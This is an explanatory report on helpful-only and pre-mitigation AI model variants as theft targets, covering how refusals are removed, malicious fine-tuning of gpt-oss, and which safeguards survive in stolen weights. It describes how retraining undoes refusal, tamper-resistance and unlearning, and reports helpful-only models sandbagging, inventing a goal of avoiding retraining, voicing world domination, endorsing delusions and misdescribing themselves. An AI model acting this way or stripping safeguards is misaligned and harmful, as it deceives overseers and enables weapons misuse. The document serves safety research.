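# Helpful-Only and Pre-Mitigation AI Models as Targets for Theft

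## What helpful-only and pre-mitigation models are

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI model that its developer has trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. A pre-mitigation model is a version from before the developer applied some or all of its safety measures. The companies that build the most capable language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep such versions for testing and do not offer them to ordinary customers. They test these versions because a developer learns little about how much a chatbot could tell someone about a dangerous virus if the chatbot declines to discuss it.

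These versions are also an obvious target for theft. A thief who copies the version customers use gets a model that still refuses to help with a weapon, and has to remove those refusals before the model is of much use for that purpose. Stealing the helpful-only version avoids that work. How much work this saves depends on where the model's safeguards are located.

### Weights, training and safeguards

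A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers (billions or more) set during training. A comparatively short program uses them to turn one piece of text into another. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model and train it further, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Much of a model's knowledge of subjects like virology or computer networks comes from this stage. The resulting model, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions in the same style.

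Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Anthropic used reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's public safety document. In these techniques, a person or another model rates the answers, and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. Post-training also adds skill. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. A helpful-only model already has this added skill. A thief who wanted a model without refusals could in principle take a base model instead, but would get a clumsier tool and would have to supply the missing post-training.

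Refusal training is one part of post-training. The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests, which changes the model's weights. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the knowledge of chemistry, not in a separate file, so anyone who copies the weights copies both.

Outer safeguards run on the developer's computers, around the model, and include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), account checks and monitoring for misuse. OpenAI says it prepared its model GPT-6 Astra for release with several layers of defence against cyber abuse: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Of these, only the trained refusals are in the weights. A paragraph of text can also act as an outer safeguard. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where safety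 instructions precede the conversation, than through the programming interface without them.

### Four kinds of variant

People in the field loosely use several names for models that lack some of their safeguards. For theft, the relevant question is whether each kind of model has its own weights.

A helpful-only model has different weights from a version trained to refuse, because refusal training changes the weights. Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, define helpful-only models as ones "trained without safety alignment constraints" that never refuse, and report that leading AI companies use them widely as internal tools. Outside researchers had no access to those tools, so Zhao and Dong made their own versions from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and published them as separate sets of weights. Their versions refused between zero and three of 100 harmful test prompts.

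"Pre-mitigation" describes a stage in a model's preparation, but the term is uninformative unless the missing mitigations are specified. It can refer to a base model, an assistant that has had every kind of post-training except refusal training, or a finished, refusing model to which the developer has not yet attached classifiers. The first two have different weights from the model customers will use. The third has the same weights, so stealing it before the classifiers are attached gains the thief only time.

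A reduced-safeguard configuration is the ordinary model run with some of its outer safeguards off, so it needs no separate weights. OpenAI uses this setup to measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. In the tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attackers faced the main model without its outer production safeguards. The model still refused most of their requests because its refusal training was intact.

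OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This slightly blurs the boundary between weights and configuration, because one set of weights can support more than one level of caution, and something outside the weights selects the level.

A capability-maximised variant goes further than any of these, because the developer trains it to be better at something dangerous in order to find the worst that a determined misuser could achieve. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss, training versions of it in biology and in cybersecurity before releasing the original for public download. Developers do this because ordinary tests show only the minimum a model can do. OpenAI notes of Astra's evaluations that extra fine-tuning or better supporting software could bring out abilities that the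 tests missed. The variant has its own weights, which include the results of dangerous training that a helpful-only model lacks. A thief who stole them would not have to do that training or find somebody who could.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, are the clearest current case of models that differ outside the weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. According to Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in cybersecurity and biology.

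The arrangement dates from June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Fable 5's safeguards judged a query too risky, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Users could easily mistake the result for a weaker model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) recounts that users complained in July that Fable 5 had become dumber, until an outside benchmarking firm found that the weights were unchanged and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. With version 5.1, in September, Anthropic itself published figures showing how much the safeguards lowered performance. Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards had interfered with tasks that, by paddo's account, had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

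Mythos 5.1 is not Anthropic's helpful-only model, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes it at one point as having "no safeguards". The same document reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It also lists a separate helpful-only version, which Anthropic used to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign. "No safeguards" must therefore mean that Mythos lacks the extra, domain-specific layer of safeguards but still has its refusal training.

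Version 5.1 therefore came in at least three forms on at least two sets of weights. The difference between Fable and Mythos matters a lot to someone trying to get hold of an account, since Anthropic vets those who apply for Mythos. It would not matter to someone who copied the weights, because Fable and Mythos share the same ones. That person would care whether they had the shared weights or the helpful-only ones.

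### Where the terms come from

The terms date from 2021, when *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic still cites the paper for that phrase in its system card for Opus 4.6. In 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, split helpfulness and harmlessness into two datasets. Crowdworkers produced the first by asking for ordinary help and picking the better answer, and the second by trying to provoke harmful answers. The two aims conflicted, since a model can be perfectly harmless by refusing every request.

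Once the data was separated into helpfulness and harmlessness sets, a developer could train a model on the helpfulness set alone, which is all "helpful-only" originally meant. Later in 2022, Bai and colleagues used such a model as the starting point for their *Constitutional AI* method, which then trained it to be harmless. The helpful-only model was an intermediate step in making the product, so nobody had to build it separately.

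OpenAI arrived at a similar concept through risk management. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for scoring each model's risk before and after mitigations, and allowed deployment only if the post-mitigation score was medium or lower. System cards such as the one for o1 in 2024 therefore reported results for both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions. The pre-mitigation version generally lacked the released model's additional safety training, which made it similar to Anthropic's helpful-only models.

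### What a refusal does to a test score

Developers keep these variants mainly because refusals distort the results of dangerous-capability tests. In these tests, evaluators give the model questions or tasks, such as how to fix a failed virology experiment, and grade its answers. A refusal earns no marks, so a low score can reflect inability, unwillingness, or both, and only the inability would remain if somebody removed the refusals.

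The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra shows how far apart the two can be. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in the making of biological threats, the kind of knowledge people gain only through practice. OpenAI uses the consensus score of human experts, 80%, as its warning threshold. Astra scored 63.33%, but when OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90.00%, a difference of 16 questions that put the model above the threshold. On a separate set of virology questions, the same adjustment raised the score only from 55.78% to 63.11%, and both figures were far above the 31% threshold.

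The adjusted figure, which OpenAI calls a conservative upper bound, rises as a model refuses more questions. A model that refused all 60 would score 100%, whatever it knew. OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes some very large jumps in reported scores mostly to safety training. The adjustment is a sensible precaution, but it becomes a weaker measure of what a model knows as refusal training improves. A helpful-only model avoids this problem because it attempts the questions, so graders can mark its answers.

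Refusals do not distort every test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with refusal in Claude Opus 4.6, the model's scores on questions about laboratory protocols and molecular cloning did not change significantly, presumably because it was already willing to answer them. Refusals distort results most on the most alarming subjects, where developers most need reliable scores.

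A model can have several helpful-only versions, each a set of weights that somebody could copy. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 using snapshots, which are copies of the model from various points in training. Several had received broad safety training, several were helpful-only, and one was the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better in biology and related fields, others in cybersecurity or autonomous work, and Anthropic took the highest score that any of them achieved. For the slower tests, in which experts probed the model or volunteers attempted tasks with its help, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It compared automated test results and concluded that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model in the ways that mattered for risk, so a thief who copied it could expect similar capabilities.

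The variants have other uses too. A helpful-only version of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, conducted and scored the automated audits of Opus 4.6's behaviour, roughly 2,400 investigations for each model under comparison. An auditor has to play dishonest or malicious users, so a model that kept refusing to do so would be useless. The older variant was therefore still in use when its successor came out. Zhao and Dong suggest also using such models to write harmful text for training classifiers and to give researchers a baseline for judging safety-trained models. These uses give a developer reason to keep the weights where staff can run them after pre-release testing ends.

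### Known thefts

Nobody has publicly documented the theft of a helpful-only model from a leading developer. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of any model's weights being stolen. Weights have leaked, however, through people the developer had given them to. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. As far as is publicly known, nobody broke into the developer's own systems in either case.

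Bengio and colleagues' finding does not cover 2026, and it is weak evidence of safety even for the years it does cover. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a victim may never notice the theft, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Thieves also have much more to gain now than in 2023. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, and OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

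## How the variants are trained and how well they work

Developers publish little about how they make their helpful-only models, although the method affects what a thief would get. Some of these models comply with nearly everything and otherwise behave much like the released version. Others still sometimes refuse, encourage users' delusions or give hostile answers to harmless questions. A developer can make a helpful-only model by leaving out refusal training, training a finished model to stop refusing, or training a model on a written description of a helpful-only character. Anyone who has a finished model's weights can also edit them directly to suppress refusals.

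### Leaving out refusal training

Anthropic trained its helpful-only models of 2022 this way, but the approach has since become less dependable. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) trained open-weight base models to follow instructions, using only harmless mathematics transcripts. The models also followed instructions on other subjects, but some of them often refused harmful requests, which nothing in the transcripts had taught them to do. They probably learned to refuse in pretraining, since the web now contains many conversations in which a chatbot declines to help.

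A developer may therefore have to add some training towards compliance even to a model that never went through refusal training. It is unclear which method Anthropic uses now. Anthropic says the helpful-only snapshot in its tests of Mythos 5.1 had "harmlessness safeguards removed", which could describe a model that learned to refuse and then unlearned it, or one that skipped refusal training.

### Training a finished model to comply

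OpenAI starts from a model that already refuses unsafe requests, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%. With a little tuning, the model also kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

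OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company made helpful-only versions of other recent models in the same way, most recently ChatGPT agent. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. So by August 2025 the company had a no-refusals version of a model it considered potentially dangerous.

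Outsiders can do something similar to open-weight models, though the resulting models perform somewhat worse. Zhao and Dong made their helpful-only models, called Jinx, with what they describe as a relatively simple recipe. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 89% of their harmful test prompts, and the Jinx version refused none. The Jinx version scored 62.56% on GPQA, down from the original's 66.85%, and 80.08% on a set of 64 mathematics problems, down from 87.11%. The Jinx version of a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lost almost 12 points in mathematics.

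OpenAI had an advantage because it could use the training system it uses for its own reasoning models. Wallace and colleagues found that training this way largely preserved the model's ability to reason. A thief who steals a developer's own helpful-only model benefits from that more careful training.

### Flaws in existing helpful-only models

The most detailed public study of how these models behave is by Khursheed and colleagues, and came out of research fellowships at Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It covers five models: Anthropic's internal helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; the Jinx version of Qwen3-32B; and an "abliterated" Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, meaning that somebody edited its weights directly to suppress refusals. All five had flaws, which varied a lot from model to model. The researchers could not trace the causes because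 the makers have not published their training methods.

Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused requests from StrongREJECT, a standard collection of harmful requests, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 did so to some extent. Newer models have a milder form of the same problem. Anthropic reports that helpful-only Mythos 5.1, like helpful-only Mythos 5 before it, occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions about risk.

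Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 complied with harmful requests, but when the user asked about the answer they had just given, they often expressed regret and called it inappropriate. Khursheed and colleagues conclude that these models had probably not learned helpful-only behaviour very deeply. Training had stopped the refusals but left much of the original assistant's character in place.

A more worrying flaw is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow kind of bad thing makes it behave badly in general. The researchers tested for it partly with eight open-ended questions from earlier work. Jinx often gave very misaligned answers, such as suggesting that users take dangerous or criminal actions or writing of wanting to dominate the world, and it occasionally made up instructions to "ignore human laws and values". Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much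 more rarely, and most of them expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could assist users better. The researchers note that even this fairly innocent-sounding preference could be very dangerous in a highly capable model.

OpenAI found the same problem in a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, its main chatbot model of 2024. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a second model to judge what share of the helpful-only model's answers to a set of questions were misaligned. The share was 7% before any further training, and training on some kinds of harmless data raised it up to threefold. They did not establish whether other helpful-only models behave the same way. If they do, a thief who trained a stolen one on ordinary material, perhaps to adapt it to another language or a particular job, could unintentionally make it less predictable.

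Most of the models that Khursheed and colleagues tested also went along with users who described delusions. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 did this, as did Jinx and the abliterated Qwen. It seems that a model trained not to refuse requests can also stop questioning absurd statements.

In one test, helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, much more often than ordinary Opus 4.5. The test gives the model a goal, then shows it information suggesting that doing well at simple arithmetic will get in the way of that goal. The ordinary model often noted in its written reasoning that the situation was a test, whereas the helpful-only version explicitly put the goal ahead of accuracy. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less.

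Most of the models also complied with harmful requests when the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation) told them to refuse, even though they could follow other system prompts. A model that did what its operator wanted would have refused. This suggests that the training had broken the models' ability to refuse and had not made them more obedient in general.

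The models based on Qwen did poorly on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, because Alibaba trains Qwen not to answer questions about them. With reasoning switched on, ordinary Qwen3.5 refused such questions or gave pro-party answers 93.5% of the time, and pro-party answers made up 72.5% of all its responses. The abliterated version no longer refused, but 96.5% of its answers took the party's side, so propaganda had mostly replaced the refusals. Jinx refused or gave a pro-party answer 55% of the time, so its perfect record on Zhao and Dong's harmful prompts did not extend to these topics. None of the three helpful-only Claude models did either more than 7% of the time.

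### What character training repaired

To find out where these flaws come from, Khursheed and colleagues made their own helpful-only models by training Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small Anthropic model) and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Most of the same flaws appeared, and the misalignment generally grew as training went on. As a control, the researchers repeated part of the training with the same amount of harmless data in place of the harmful examples. Those models rarely complied with harmful requests and did not become badly misaligned, so the flaws came from the compliance examples and not from the extra training itself.

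The researchers then tried to give the models a consistent character. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a helpful-only model should behave, and added conversations about it to the training. In a second version, they also trained on synthetic documents based on the constitution, so that the model would learn the description roughly as it learns facts about the world. The Haiku model trained only on conversations often cited the constitution in its reasoning and reminded itself that it had no reason to refuse, while the one also trained on documents almost never mentioned the constitution and just did the task.

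Models trained with either approach still complied with harmful requests at a high rate, but they gave fewer misaligned answers, expressed less regret, and were better at refusing when a system prompt told them to. The Qwen versions also censored less. To check whether the misalignment had merely become harder to find, the researchers gave the models a series of harmful requests and then asked them questions about seeking power. Misaligned answers increased slightly in the document-trained models but stayed well below the level of other helpful-only models. An informal search for other triggers found none that worked consistently.

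Some flaws remained. The retrained models still often went along with delusions, although part of the training aimed to prevent this. The document-trained versions sandbagged more than either ordinary models or the other helpful-only ones. Sometimes they did so without being given a goal, and invented one in their written reasoning, such as avoiding retraining. When asked whether they were helpful-only, they often described themselves as ordinary safety-trained models. The new models also gave more misaligned answers when they replied without reasoning first.

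### Which flaws would matter to a thief

Several of these defects inconvenience a developer but matter little to a thief. A statement of regret comes only after the model has given the harmful answer. A thief has no reason to write a system prompt asking for refusals. A thief can respond to an occasional refusal by trying again or by training the model further, as outsiders already do with open-weight models. Language is not much of an obstacle either, since Khursheed and colleagues found that the Qwen models they trained entirely in English also complied with harmful requests in Chinese.

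Flaws that make the answers unreliable are more serious. Anthropic had specialists try to plan chemical and biological attacks with help from the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. The model gave overoptimistic plans and assured users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, then readily revised the plans when challenged. Reviewers found scaling errors of an order of magnitude, and figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic says other models also have these faults, but they may be more pronounced in helpful-only models. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of the errors, while others tended to carry them forward.

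A thief's expertise would affect how much they got out of such a model. Anthropic's biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for the help it provided, indicating that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. A novice might be just as impressed by the answers but unable to tell which parts were wrong.

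A flawed helpful-only model can still be much more useful than the ordinary version to someone who wants to misuse it. In Anthropic's test of whether a model could run an online influence campaign by itself, the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused. The helpful-only version took part, but Anthropic found it well below the ability needed to run a campaign autonomously. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 later scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern about harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test may have become too easy and its targets were simulated people.

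A thief who had the weights could also try to repair the model. Khursheed and colleagues have published their repair method, and a government with its own AI researchers could probably apply it. A small criminal group might have to use the model unrepaired. Someone who had stolen only access to the model couldn't repair it, because that requires changing the weights.

### A deliberately dangerous gpt-oss

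OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most detailed public account of capability-maximised variants, which are given extra training in a dangerous field. The company ran the study before releasing the model's weights because it could not withdraw them afterwards. In the study, Wallace and colleagues used a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That description would also fit a capable thief who had stolen a closed model and wanted to make it more dangerous.

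For biology, OpenAI combined compliance training with practice at using a web browser and specialist material, some of it from its own collections. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. OpenAI did not release the weights of either version.

The comparison models included DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers. OpenAI also compared the biology version with a helpful-only version of o3, then one of its strongest models, to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 with jailbreaks. On the cybersecurity tests, OpenAI used ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

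The biology results varied widely by task. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the maximised version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. OpenAI graded the answers with a pre-mitigation version of an older model, o1-preview. The maximised version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had added training aimed at that weakness.

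The biology version scored slightly below o3 overall. It did one point better on questions about tacit knowledge and worse on all of OpenAI's other biology tests. The model card, which used the final release version of gpt-oss, shows o3 ahead on tacit knowledge too. On four other tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the biology version performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI concluded that even a maximised gpt-oss was below its "High" threshold and would add little to what people could already do with other open-weight models.

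Extra training achieved even less in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges, the maximised version scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error, and 3 percentage points below o3. In five simulated computer networks, which required a series of connected steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

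Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from the browser, so a thief who stole a plain helpful-only version and connected it to the web might get much of the benefit. On the cybersecurity tests, the original gpt-oss never refused, so removing refusals could not help. The browser hardly helped either. The model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts and found useful information with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which training on hacking puzzles did not fix.

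### How far to trust the gpt-oss results

The study may have underestimated what a determined attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that the model had only basic tools. However, the comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss, because OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned only its own model and tested the standard versions of the others.

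METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent recommendations. OpenAI only partly met the sixth, which was to set out clear criteria for when a model counts as "High". The company told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI considered the maximised gpt-oss to be below the "High" threshold, but not how far below.

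METR also notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. This omission matters more for theft than for an open release, because the groups most able to steal weights from a leading developer include governments, which could afford much more than the training in the study, while many of the people who can download gpt-oss could never afford even that.

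### What has changed since 2025

OpenAI could reassure people about gpt-oss because even the maximised version remained slightly behind o3, a model that it did not consider highly dangerous. Its newer models are much more capable than o3. In April 2026 SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the outer biology filters switched off, and the model outscored all the human experts on its tests of expert-level knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treats all three models as "High" in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Eleven months earlier, OpenAI had been unable to push gpt-oss over that threshold even with deliberately malicious training.

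A capability-maximised version of a current model would start from that much higher level. It might be more dangerous than anything on the market, because it would combine a frontier model's abilities with specialist training and no refusals. The gpt-oss results suggest that specialist training would account for the smaller part of the difference, at least in biology. But they are a poor guide to cybersecurity in 2026, because the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back are much less severe in today's models.

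Nobody has publicly described a maximised version of a 2026 frontier model, but OpenAI has used the method on at least one closed model, o4-mini. It sent METR preliminary results from malicious fine-tuning of that model before the gpt-oss experiments. A thief who obtained fine-tuned weights like these would also not have to assemble the training data. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have, so people without that expertise would gain the most from skipping this step.

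## Which safeguards remain in stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights does not get the account checks, monitoring, classifiers or system prompts that surround it. The copy does retain the effects of refusal training and of three less familiar safeguards. Tamper-resistant training aims to keep a model safe even if someone with the weights trains it further. Unlearning tries to erase particular knowledge that a model has already learned. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it.

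| Safeguard | Location | Present in a stolen released model? | Present in a stolen helpful-only model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Developer's customer systems | No | No |
| Monitoring | Developer's servers | No | No |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs beside the model | No | No |
| System prompt | Text sent with each conversation | No | No |
| Refusal training | Weights | Yes, until the thief removes it | No, apart from occasional leftover refusals |
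| Tamper-resistant training | Weights | Yes, but further training can undo it | Probably not |
| Unlearning | Weights | Yes, but further training can undo it | Only if the developer applied it before making the variant |
| Data filtering | No component; the weights simply lack the knowledge | Yes | Yes, if both versions share a filtered base model |

### Safeguards outside the weights

The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and ban accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why these measures do not work for models that anyone can download, and the same reasons apply to a stolen one. The thief sends no requests to the developer, so the developer has no account to check and no traffic to monitor. Casper and colleagues also say that anyone who has the model can trivially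 disable input and output filters, though a thief would not need to, because the weights run without them.

Some monitoring is more closely tied to the model because it reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Google DeepMind's safety strategy, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), includes classifiers that do this. A stolen copy produces the same activations, but the classifier is a separate component, and its alarms achieve nothing unless someone at the developer can respond to them.

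A system prompt is only text, so a thief can omit or replace it. GPT-6 Astra's adjustable level of caution is probably not a safeguard either, since anyone running its weights independently would presumably choose the least cautious setting.

The developer also cannot fix the stolen copy later. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which the company cannot recall. A developer cannot recall a stolen model either, and any improvement to its refusals after the theft will not reach the thief's copy.

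Government testers have already measured closed models in something close to the state in which a weight thief would have them. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the American closed models in the comparison ran with their system-level safeguards disabled, although the public versions have them enabled. In one set of 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the most cyber-capable comparison models ran code of their choosing on 20 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 on none. An ordinary customer might do much worse with the same closed models, because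 classifiers could block work that they would not block for a thief with the weights.

Even good classifiers don't make a released model less useful to someone who has stolen its weights. If the released and helpful-only versions come from the same base model and have had otherwise similar training, the main difference between the stolen copies is refusal training. Stealing the helpful-only version therefore mainly saves the thief the work of removing the refusals.

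### Safeguards that training can undo

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests much more than what it knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites an argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. Tamper-resistant training and unlearning are meant to make deeper changes, but neither has worked well against people who can change the weights.

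*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a tamper-resistance method called circuit breaking, which had done best in earlier comparisons. Circuit breaking trains a model to keep its usual activations on harmless text. On harmful text, it pushes the activations in directions unrelated to the original ones, which scrambles the model's processing of the subject. The paper also tested a version that disturbs the model's activations during training to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist.

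Both versions suppressed knowledge of dangerous biology about as well as data filtering did, but they quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the models further, even on unrelated Wikipedia text. A thief who adapted such a model to some ordinary task could therefore remove the protection by accident. The researchers did not test TAR, a well-known alternative, because it took a lot of computation and earlier studies had found that it held up poorly against further training and made models less fluent. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at best make removing them sufficiently laborious.

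Developers have little reason to put circuit breaking into a helpful-only model, because it would scramble the answers on the subjects they want to test. If they make the helpful-only model by retraining a finished model to comply, as OpenAI does, that retraining might remove any circuit breaking in the original.

Unlearning would be more useful if it erased knowledge. Shah and colleagues write that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal, but that doing so has "remained elusive technically" and might damage too many legitimate uses. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested RMU, one of the better methods, which trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject produces random-looking activations. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When they then trained the model on medical papers, its performance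 on medical text improved steeply almost at once, as one would expect if RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge.

### Knowledge the model never learned

Data filtering differs from the other safeguards in the table because a thief cannot uncover knowledge the model never learned. A helpful-only model built on a filtered base would attempt every question but would often answer questions on the filtered subject incorrectly. Data filtering is the only safeguard in the table that could work as well in a stolen helpful-only model as in a stolen released one.

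O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (the short fragments of text that a language model reads). One model used the ordinary data. For the others, software first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed.

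The researchers then gave the models questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

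Rathi and Radford filtered training data more precisely, removing individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and filtering had a larger effect on larger models. With token filtering, the largest model would have needed more than 7,000 times as much computing to match an unfiltered model on medicine, compared with about 30 times when whole documents were removed. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and, when asked an open question, described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

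These are small models by current standards, and developers have not shown comparable results for a frontier model. Casper and colleagues report mixed evidence on filtering. It has made safeguards more durable when researchers removed material on a whole field of science, but it has helped less with narrower scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. They also cite one ineffective attempt at filtering, in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Results are hard to compare because developers often do not say how much data they removed.

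Whatever filtering Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1 did not remove the weapons-related abilities the company warned about, and a thief who stole the helpful-only version would get those too. Developers could try to adopt the protection that O'Brien and colleagues achieved in a small model, but their current models do not generally appear to have it.

### Restoring filtered knowledge

A thief with the weights could try to teach a filtered model the material that was kept out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by training their models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter was meant to catch. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the other safeguards they tested. Rathi and Radford got a similar result with medicine. Their largest model trained with medical tokens removed needed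 13 times as many tokens to catch up with an ordinary model as their largest unlearned model did.

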